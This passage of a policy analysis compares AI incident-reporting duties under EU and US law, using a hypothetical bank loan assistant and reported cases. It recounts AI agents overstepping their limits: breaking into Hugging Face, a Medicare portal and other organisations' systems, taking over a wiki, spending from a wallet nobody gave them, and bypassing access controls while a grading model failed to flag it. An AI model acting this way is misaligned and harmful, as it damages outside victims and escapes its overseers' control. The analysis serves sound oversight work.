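It is less certain whether European law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI notified the AI Office, but that does not prove it had to. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so that companies will report doubtful cases. Hennis links the company's report to a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office about Hugging Face and not about the wiki or a later case involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting its duty to report rather narrowly.

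The argument against having to report the breach is that it caused none of the harms listed in Article 3(49). Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure suffered irreversible disruption. Cleaning up the servers cost money, but the draft guidance for high-risk systems treats damage to property as serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. Servers that engineers can wipe and rebuild can still serve theirs. Fischer and Presta consider that the definition arguably does not cover the breach.

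On the other side, they report that the Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. A break-in might also qualify if the agents read the personal data of people in Europe, because it may then have infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. On that argument, whether two otherwise identical break-ins are reportable could depend on which files the agents opened.

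Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite this article for the view that the Act arguably did not apply, which overstates the difference between the two analyses. Both find that the Act's definition of a reportable incident does not reliably cover a break-in by an AI agent. OpenAI was probably right to report the breach, because the Commission's guidelines supported reporting, but a company willing to go to court could probably have made a respectable case that it did not have to.

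The AI Office has not settled the question. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing a Euronews report, recounts that the office judged the two companies' disclosed documents insufficient and asked both for more. Anthropic's case concerned a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The AI Office can ask about those duties whether or not the breach was a serious incident, so the requests are weak evidence of how it reads Article 3(49). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has also asked how many incidents occurred and where they affected the EU.

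### Training and internal use

A further problem is that the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to providers that place systems or models on the EU market or put systems into service. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, but the Act describes these as tests that somebody deliberately runs outside the laboratory to gather data. An agent that reaches the open internet by accident has left the laboratory, but nobody planned such a test.

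The Code of Practice narrows this gap for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Code's commitment on serious incidents applies throughout a model's life, not only after release. But signing the Code is voluntary, and the commitment still uses the Act's idea of a serious incident, so a model that behaves alarmingly in training but harms nobody falls below the threshold whether or not its developer has signed.

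American law covers even less. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the event involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or triggers industry-specific rules. GovAI recommends that legislators extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Legislators could borrow the definition of a control incident, which already covers development and evaluation but is not currently binding on anyone.

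The main objection is that there would be too many events. Agents in training learn partly by trial and error, and some of what they try is out of bounds. If a developer runs a million training episodes a week and an agent oversteps its task in 0.1% of them, there will be 1,000 events a week, nearly all of them harmless attempts that the test environment blocked. A legal definition that included every one would make the few that matter hard to find, which is why the Commission wants a filter in its guidance.

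Defining incidents by what an action reaches would filter events better than defining them by harm. Any uninstructed action that reaches a person or system outside the developer could count as an incident, however small its effect, and so could any that disables monitoring. The visa applications and the Hugging Face breach would both count as incidents, even though one did its target almost no harm. The developer could record blocked attempts as near misses and count them by type. This rule would not cover the harm to the bank's applicants, which comes from decisions the assistant is supposed to make, so their cases need a definition based on harm.

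## Reports: who must be told, and how soon

Once a company decides that an event is a reportable incident, it has between four hours and fifteen days to tell an authority. The deadline depends mostly on which law covers the event. It is set in hours under European laws on software and data, and in days under most rules on AI.

### The duties compared

*Article 73* of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the reporting deadlines for high-risk systems. For the most powerful general-purpose models, the Act only requires providers to report "without undue delay", as act legal quotes it, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. In the United States, state laws impose the reporting duties. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report an agent that breaks out of its limits.

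| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | First deadline | Follow-up | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | National law decides |
| Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other listed harms | An update at least every four weeks; a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the Act |
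| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | None specified | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None specified | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

Article 73, like the monitoring duty, is not expected to bind providers before December 2027. The Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover includes the deployer's duties but not Article 73, so the penalty for a late report is uncertain and left to each country. However, a provider with no reporting procedure at all breaches another duty that is on the list.

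The Code's five-day limit is relevant to the dispute about Hugging Face because it suggests that the Code's drafters regarded a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, even though Article 3(49) doesn't name one. The AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

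The older duties concern software and data:

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | First deadline | Follow-up | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Breach of security that affects personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority; also the people affected, if the risk to them is high | 72 hours for the authority; no fixed number for the people | Missing details, as they emerge | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
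| NIS2 | Significant incident | National cyber response team or authority | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notification | Final report a month after the notification | National maximum of at least €10 million or 2% for the most important organisations |
| DORA | Major incident affecting a financial firm's technology | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware | Second report within 72 hours of the first; final report a month after that | National law decides |
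| Cyber Resilience Act | A product's vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident that affects its security | National cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 for a fuller notification | Final report 14 days after a fix exists, or a month after notifying an incident | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report since 11 September 2026, but its article on fines does not take effect until December 2027.

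The EU may soon extend the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours. The Commission proposed this in November 2025 in a package of changes to the EU's other digital laws, alongside the amendments to the AI Act. The package would also limit GDPR reports to breaches that pose a high risk to people, and let companies file reports under several laws, including the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA, through one website run by ENISA. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the figures in the table still apply.

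### Hours for break-ins, days for harm

A security team usually learns of a break-in from a specific event, such as an alarm or a log entry showing an unknown address downloading files. The team may not know how the intruder got in, but it knows enough for a first report. Reporting quickly also protects others, because an authority that hears within a day that attackers are exploiting a certain program can warn everyone else who runs it.

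Discrimination by the loan assistant does not set off an alarm. The bank needs about three weeks of applications from the affected group to collect the 370 reviewed files that would normally reveal a gap of 6% against 2%. Someone must then determine whether the assistant caused the gap and whether it is unlawful. If the bank had to report within 24 hours of first suspecting discrimination, most of its reports would describe chance variation.

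The AI Act's deadlines have a precedent in the EU's medical device regulation, which gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 for a death and 2 for a serious threat to public health. Like the bank, a manufacturer that hears of the death of a patient with an implant has to work out whether its product was the cause, because patients with implants also die of other causes.

This reasoning doesn't apply to agents that break into computers. Such a break-in is an event with logs at both ends, and the victim needs to know as quickly as after any other attack. The Code's five days and California's fifteen seem too long for that. New York's 72 hours would be better, but few break-ins will meet its law's narrow definition of an incident.

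### When a provider "becomes aware"

Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, treats the deadlines as starting only when the provider is aware of the incident and a causal link is likely. Read literally, the article starts the 15 days at awareness alone, and the causal link only obliges the provider to report sooner.

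The two readings rarely lead to different dates. An event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm, so nobody can be aware of one without some reason to think the system led to the harm. The provider must report a death as soon as it suspects a link to the system.

The 15 days can start before the vendor knows about the incident, because they run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of it. If the bank knows on Monday and tells the vendor on Friday, the vendor may already have lost four days. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. The contract should specify whom the bank calls and how soon.

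Under the GDPR, a company that processes data for a bank must tell the bank of a breach without undue delay. The bank's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts when the bank becomes aware of the breach, which, under guidelines from the EU's data protection board, is when it receives the company's message. More generally, the guidelines treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first.

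When the reporting deadline runs from the day a company becomes aware of an incident, companies can benefit from not looking for incidents. The AI Act's main protection against this is the duty to monitor actively. A vendor that ignored months of complaints of discrimination could truthfully claim that it learned of the problem yesterday, but it would then have to explain why its monitoring hadn't found it earlier.

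### How Article 73 limits double reporting

Paragraph 9 of Article 73 applies to the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring. If other EU law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on the provider, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Paragraph 10 sets the same limit for AI in medical devices. If a scanner's software misses a tumour and the patient suffers serious harm, the manufacturer reports that under device law. It must also report under the AI Act only if the case involves a breach of fundamental rights, for example because the software works worse for one ethnic group.

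A&O Shearman applies this limit to all AI in financial services. That fits a bank that built its own assistant, because DORA binds the bank. But paragraph 9 depends on the provider's own duties, and the vendor in the example is a software company. It probably has to report every kind of serious incident unless it has an equivalent duty under some other law. This makes little difference for a loan assistant, because the harm it is most likely to cause is a breach of rights, which neither paragraph exempts.

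### A leak and a pattern of refusals

Suppose that on Monday 8 May 2028, the bank's reviewers find that the assistant wrongly refuses 6% of applicants from one ethnic group and 2% of everyone else. At 9:00 an analyst opens the folder of applications used for the review and notices that anyone with the link could read it. The access log shows that an outsider downloaded 4,000 applicants' payslips and account statements on Saturday.

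The leak is the easier case. The bank classifies it as a major incident under DORA at 14:00 and has until 18:00 to notify its financial supervisor. Since account statements are sensitive, it must also tell the applicants.

The bank takes longer to establish what happened with the refusals. It first rules out a sampling error, then runs the same applications with and without details that suggest ethnic origin. On Monday 22 May, its lawyers conclude that the assistant has probably discriminated unlawfully and on a large scale.

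| Latest date | Who reports | What | To whom | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May, 18:00 | Bank | Leak, first notification | Financial supervisor | DORA |
| 11 May, 09:00 | Bank | Leak | Data protection authority | GDPR |
| 11 May, 18:00 | Bank | Leak, second report | Financial supervisor | DORA |
| Without undue delay | Bank | Leak | The 4,000 applicants | GDPR |
| 22 May, immediately | Bank | Refusals | Vendor, then market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 26 |
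| 6 June, or 23 May to be safe | Vendor | Refusals | Market surveillance authority | AI Act, Article 73 |
| About 11 June | Bank | Leak, final report | Financial supervisor | DORA |

The vendor has two possible deadlines because the authority might argue that the bank was aware on 8 May, when it first saw the gap. Article 73 allows an incomplete initial report, so the vendor should file one by 23 May and complete it later. But it can do this only if the bank tells the vendor about its suspicion before the lawyers have finished.

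The GDPR's 72-hour deadline does not apply to the refusals, because no breach of security caused them. For AI that banks use in lending, the AI Act normally makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority as well. The supervisor may therefore receive reports on both problems, but on different forms and weeks apart. After receiving the vendor's report, the supervisor must take appropriate measures within seven days, tell the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and notify the Commission.

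The vendor should also inform the model supplier. A supplier that has signed the Code and whose model has systemic risk must report to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that the model was involved. The Cyber Resilience Act would require the vendor to give the early warning within 24 hours only if the outsider had exploited a vulnerability in the vendor's product. Even then, the Act may not cover an assistant sold purely as an online service.

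The applicants whose payslips leaked will be told about the leak within days, but Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the applicants whom the assistant wrongly refused about the error.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

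OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare statistics portal, found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or passwords.

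OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
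| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to confirmation of the vulnerability | 5 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. EU law and New York's law are both meant to prevent such delays. Counting from 12 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 15 August and the Code's five-day limit on 17 August.

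However, a deadline would have shortened only the 29 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done, and only better monitoring could have reduced that. Detection took up an even larger share of the delay in another case, which Hoefer describes. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticised the delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew about the tip.

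The email also went to the wrong place, and its subject was a "security vulnerability", the term an outside researcher would use to report a weakness in a server. Services Australia needed to know that someone's agent had already used the weakness. If the email had reported an intrusion and gone to the agency's round-the-clock security centre, it would probably not have waited for a daily sweep.

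The AI rules in the first table would not have solved this problem, because they name public authorities as the recipients of reports. None of them requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its agent broke into, so a developer could report to California on time without telling the victim.

### The White House's plan for a federal process

The American government has so far relied on pressure. In early October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Gold calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026).

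The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their voluntary practices, which include channels for reporting control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

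Emil Michael has said that the government could use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*). Since then the government has shifted its emphasis towards incentives. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, citing Reuters). On 7 December, the White House told regulators to review their policies and encourage companies to share information about cyber threats voluntarily (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026). Agencies have 12 months to do this, and the memo eases liability for companies that report (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12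 months*, 2026).

Michael's reporting system does not appear to have been published, so developers still have no federal form, deadline or definition to follow. As written, the instruction to disclose "immediately" is stricter than any statute in the tables, but it is unclear which events it covers or what happens to a company that ignores it.

### Seven design choices

Designing a reporting system involves more than setting a deadline. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim identify seven choices and compare systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column applies their framework to Article 73.

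| Choice | Options | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, outsiders, employees, companies, governments | Providers to national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Safety and rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm | Harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory |
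| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Known to the authority |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Mainly regulatory action |

The choice of goal constrains the other choices. Wei and Heim find that reporting systems rarely pursue both learning and accountability, because each calls for a different design. Fear of fines discourages companies from reporting voluntarily to an agency that can impose them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for the two goals. The Commission has nevertheless given Article 73 several purposes, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists as early warning, accountability, timely corrective measures and transparency. The authority that receives the reports can also order a recall, so a vendor's lawyer will presumably advise the vendor to write as little as the form allows.

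The industry cases also support having more than one kind of reporter. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, learns of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7%. The FAA also runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. In the loan example, the bank, the vendor, the model supplier and the applicants each know something different, and a system that takes reports only from the vendor will miss most of this information.

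Wei and Heim draw their considerations from existing practice and do not test which designs prevent harm. A bird strike is also much easier to recognise than a discriminatory refusal, so an AI incident reporting system with the same channels would probably capture a smaller share of incidents.

Two policy briefs from 2026 apply such choices to the most advanced AI. GovAI published its brief on 18 September, after the Hugging Face breach. It makes seven proposals:

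- Make reports of near misses mandatory.
- Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of the most serious events.
- Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
- Specify which data developers must keep.
- Try out safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
- Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

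The other brief is the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum's members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum wants mandatory reports to cover only precisely defined events tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm. Companies would share everything less serious voluntarily, and taking part in that exchange should not alone trigger a duty to report. The Forum also wants deadlines to allow time for thorough analysis. It warns that an authority needs staff and procedures to act on reports, and the week OpenAI's email spent moving through the Australian government supports that point.

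The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow triggers. The Forum's brief also dates from 12 May, before the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches.

### Near misses

GovAI and the Forum disagree most directly about near misses. Harmful incidents are too rare to show much on their own. Suppose a country averages two a year and the true rate doubles to four. The next year's count would still be two or fewer by chance about one time in four, so officials could easily miss the change. If there were 200 near misses a year and these also doubled, the increase would be obvious. Luck also often decides whether an event is a near miss or a harmful incident. For example, an agent that reads a list of files on a medical server could have read patients' records if they had been stored there.

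The Forum shares the worry that a broad definition would bury the important reports, and adds that companies will interpret vague terms differently. A broad definition could also discourage companies from searching old transcripts, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Each search could create hundreds of reports, and each report could lead to questions from a regulator. A company that reports many near misses may be looking harder than its competitors.

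Voluntary sharing among developers is not enough for events that reach outsiders, because the people at risk are not part of the group sharing the information. If the law defined incidents by what an action reaches, each of those events would need its own report. For attempts that the developer's controls blocked, the law could require quarterly totals, along with the number of runs searched so that totals can be compared across companies.

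### Safe harbours

A candid report includes what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that this information would also be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies make the same argument about cyber threats. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to renew a legal protection, due to expire in December, for businesses that share cyberattack data with federal agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*).

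Aviation shows that regulators can protect people who report their mistakes and still enforce the rules. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot fine anyone. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA usually waives the penalty, although it can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The argument against safe harbours is that they can leave victims to pay for the harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the government will not be a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). A company might also report everything it can think of to gain protection, including failures it had negligently ignored. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing their licence, but a large developer may regard a $1 million fine as a small expense and need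 little protection from it. Such a company probably worries much more about lawsuits, which victims would least want to give up.

It makes sense to limit how a company's incident report can be used against it while still holding the company responsible for what it did. German data protection law comes close to this. Authorities may not use a company's own breach notification to fine it unless the company agrees, but they can still investigate the breach and rely on other evidence. An AI safe harbour could work the same way, covering only reports filed on time and leaving victims' claims unaffected. Companies would not get full immunity, but they would have less reason to stay silent than they do now.

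### Public disclosure

When an incident is reported only privately, developers who do not see the report may repeat the mistake, and customers cannot judge whom to trust. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers themselves. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

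Immediate publication can also cause harm. A description of how an agent got into a server shows others how to do it, and some accounts would reveal personal data or trade secrets. By established practice, someone who finds a software vulnerability tells the owner privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days, or once a fix is out. The same practice would suit break-ins by agents. It suits discrimination less well, because publishing that an assistant treats a group unfairly doesn't help attackers, and applicants need to know in time to challenge being refused.

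California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information from them. The summary may reveal trends if there are enough reports, but with only one or two it will either identify the company or contain almost nothing.

### One regime or several

The bank's two problems led to reports under three laws. A company could reasonably ask why AI needs separate reporting rules, especially when an agent's break-in already counts as a cybersecurity incident. Adding AI questions to existing forms would be cheaper, and authorities would be less likely to each have only part of the information about an incident.

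Existing regimes would still miss a lot. The GDPR and DORA reports in the example contain nothing about the refusals. When an agent breaks into a company, cybersecurity law generally requires the victim to report it, but the victim often cannot know that the intruder was an AI agent, who ran it or what its instructions were. Because only the developer has the transcript, a separate reporting duty on developers adds information even when the victim has already reported the break-in.

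The duplication is more in the forms and offices than in the duties. A single website could send one report of an event to every authority entitled to it, with extra questions if an AI system was involved. The EU's proposed reporting website would do this for cybersecurity incidents and data breaches, but the Commission's original list of laws it would cover left out the AI Act. California's SB 53 lets the state accept reports made under a federal rule instead of its own, but only once a federal rule exists that is at least about as strict.

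## Incident records: what has been reported so far

Article 73 has no results to judge yet, but other records of AI incidents exist. US regulators collect reports about AI in medical devices and cars, researchers compile databases from news reports, OpenAI publishes some of its own incidents, and listed companies must tell investors about important risks.

### Medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report any malfunction that would probably cause such harm if it happened again, so the system covers some near misses. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

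*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports for 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. A machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. The four largest product categories made up 82%. The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but its own table contradicts this. Babic and colleagues point out that the two products with the most reports are not necessarily worse than the rest, because their makers may report more conscientiously.

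Many of the reports lack basic facts, and they lack them more often than reports about medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 65% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The paper gives 73% for the second row, but its counts come to 610 of 943, or 65%.) The missing locations matter most for AI. A device may work worse in one hospital because the patients there differ from those in its training data, and nobody can find such a pattern in reports that don't name the hospital.

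The labels are also unreliable. Only two reports are labeled as deaths, and both indicate that the device had nothing to do with the death. In another case, a patient received a false all-clear from a heart scan analysis. The report is labeled as an injury caused by the device, although the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst.

Some faults never produce a report. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. No single prediction is provably wrong, since a patient with an 80% chance of illness may still be healthy. A doctor who sees one patient therefore has no malfunction to report. Only someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes for all 100 patients can see that the device is badly calibrated. Similarly, the bank's unequal refusal rates cannot be seen in any single file.

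In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the best indication of how much the registers miss. They searched for 903 AI devices in MAUDE and in the safety notices that regulators in 18 European countries publish. Only 52 devices appeared in MAUDE, and 826 appeared in neither source. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, and about half of those (22) appeared in neither source.

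Some of these manufacturers may have found the fault themselves before it hurt anyone, which would be a success. The search also relied on device names and could have missed some reports. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (2026) describes the same difficulty, noting that the naming system for medical devices has no codes for AI, so researchers have to screen reports by hand.

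### Automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, notes that this is the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles.

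According to NHTSA, a company originally had to report any crash that injured someone or damaged property if its automated driving system had been running at some point within 30 seconds of the impact. Unlike a provider under Article 73, the company did not have to decide whether its system was to blame. The 30-second window also covers crashes in which the system hands control back to a person just before impact. The drawback is that the register includes crashes in which another driver hit a stationary robotaxi.

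Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, counts 1,493 separate crashes from July 2021 to June 2025 in which an automated driving system was engaged. By July 2026, Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, an unofficial tracker, had matched 2,686 reports to the fleets it follows. The figures are not comparable because Wiacek counts crashes over four years, while the tracker counts reports about particular fleets.

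The register has had its own quality problems. Companies often file several versions of a report, so NHTSA uses the latest. Some companies also recorded driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and the agency is still working with them to correct this. A company can report only the crashes it learns about. A robotaxi operator monitors its cars continuously, but a manufacturer may never hear of a minor crash in a car it sold years ago. The register does not include near misses.

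Even so, this is the strongest of the existing registers, because a crash has a definite time and place, deciding whether it must be reported takes little judgement, and the companies that must report are known by name.

### Databases built from the news

Most AI systems have no such register. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor began in 2018, fills part of the gap with press reports. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one numbered incident. The database had 1,140 incidents in August 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, and 1,597 by 27 July 2026. In September, the highest incident number on the database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was 1,697.

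In that incident, a Californian police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners. The system presumably worked as designed. The database therefore counts misuse of working products along with product failures, so its total does not measure how often AI malfunctions.

The OECD runs a larger and mostly automated monitor, which added about 330 reports a month in 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined its records with those of the AI Incident Database and a third collection, AIAAIC. Removing duplicates and events that caused no harm left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two thirds of these (6,129) came only from the OECD's monitor. The databases define incidents differently, but the small overlap suggests that each misses many incidents.

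All three sources depend on someone noticing a harm and a journalist finding it newsworthy, so they include a chatbot that tells a student to die but miss twenty extra wrongful refusals a month at one bank. The AI Incident Database's 40% growth in a year could therefore reflect more harm, more use of AI or more reporters covering AI.

Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that three in four businesses surveyed by the standards organisation BSI said they had experienced an AI failure in the past year. This is weak evidence, because BSI sells certification and training and a "failure" may be trivial. But if even a small share of those failures harmed someone, incident records that gain a few hundred entries a year cannot cover them.

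McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) concludes that this has not happened as planned, again mainly because of the fear of lawsuits. Many companies instead collect similar information as complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, without calling anything an incident. These records could be very useful to an authority that asked for them.

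### OpenAI's nineteen cases

OpenAI began regular disclosure after outsiders had found one of its incidents. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Its leaders had known about it for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

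On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports. Misalignment here means that a model ignores instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. By 16 October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases.

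The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI chose which 19 cases to publish and how much to say about each. It has a reason to leave out the worst ones, although it labeled two of the four cases it added in mid-October as critical.

Most of the 19 incidents date from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest reports all concern incidents in June, three of which OpenAI did not know about until August or September. In one case, OpenAI discovered in September that a model under test had made a payment on 26 June from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. The model had found the wallet's details publicly available and reasoned that the funds were effectively abandoned.

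Another model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI model, which graded the research task, did not consistently flag the behaviour and marked some of the answers correct. This grading was therefore a poor way to detect misconduct.

The concentration in May and June is hard to interpret. The models may have behaved worse in those months, more of them may have had internet access, or OpenAI may have searched those months more thoroughly. The company has since blocked live internet access during training and evaluation, which should reduce incidents, and extended its monitoring to all of that traffic, which should reveal more of those that occur. The number of reports could therefore rise or fall, and outsiders will not be able to explain the change unless OpenAI also publishes how many runs it searched.

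### Securities filings

US-listed companies must disclose risks and events that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Their filings are therefore a useful test of whether a legal duty produces reports that voluntary reporting systems lack.

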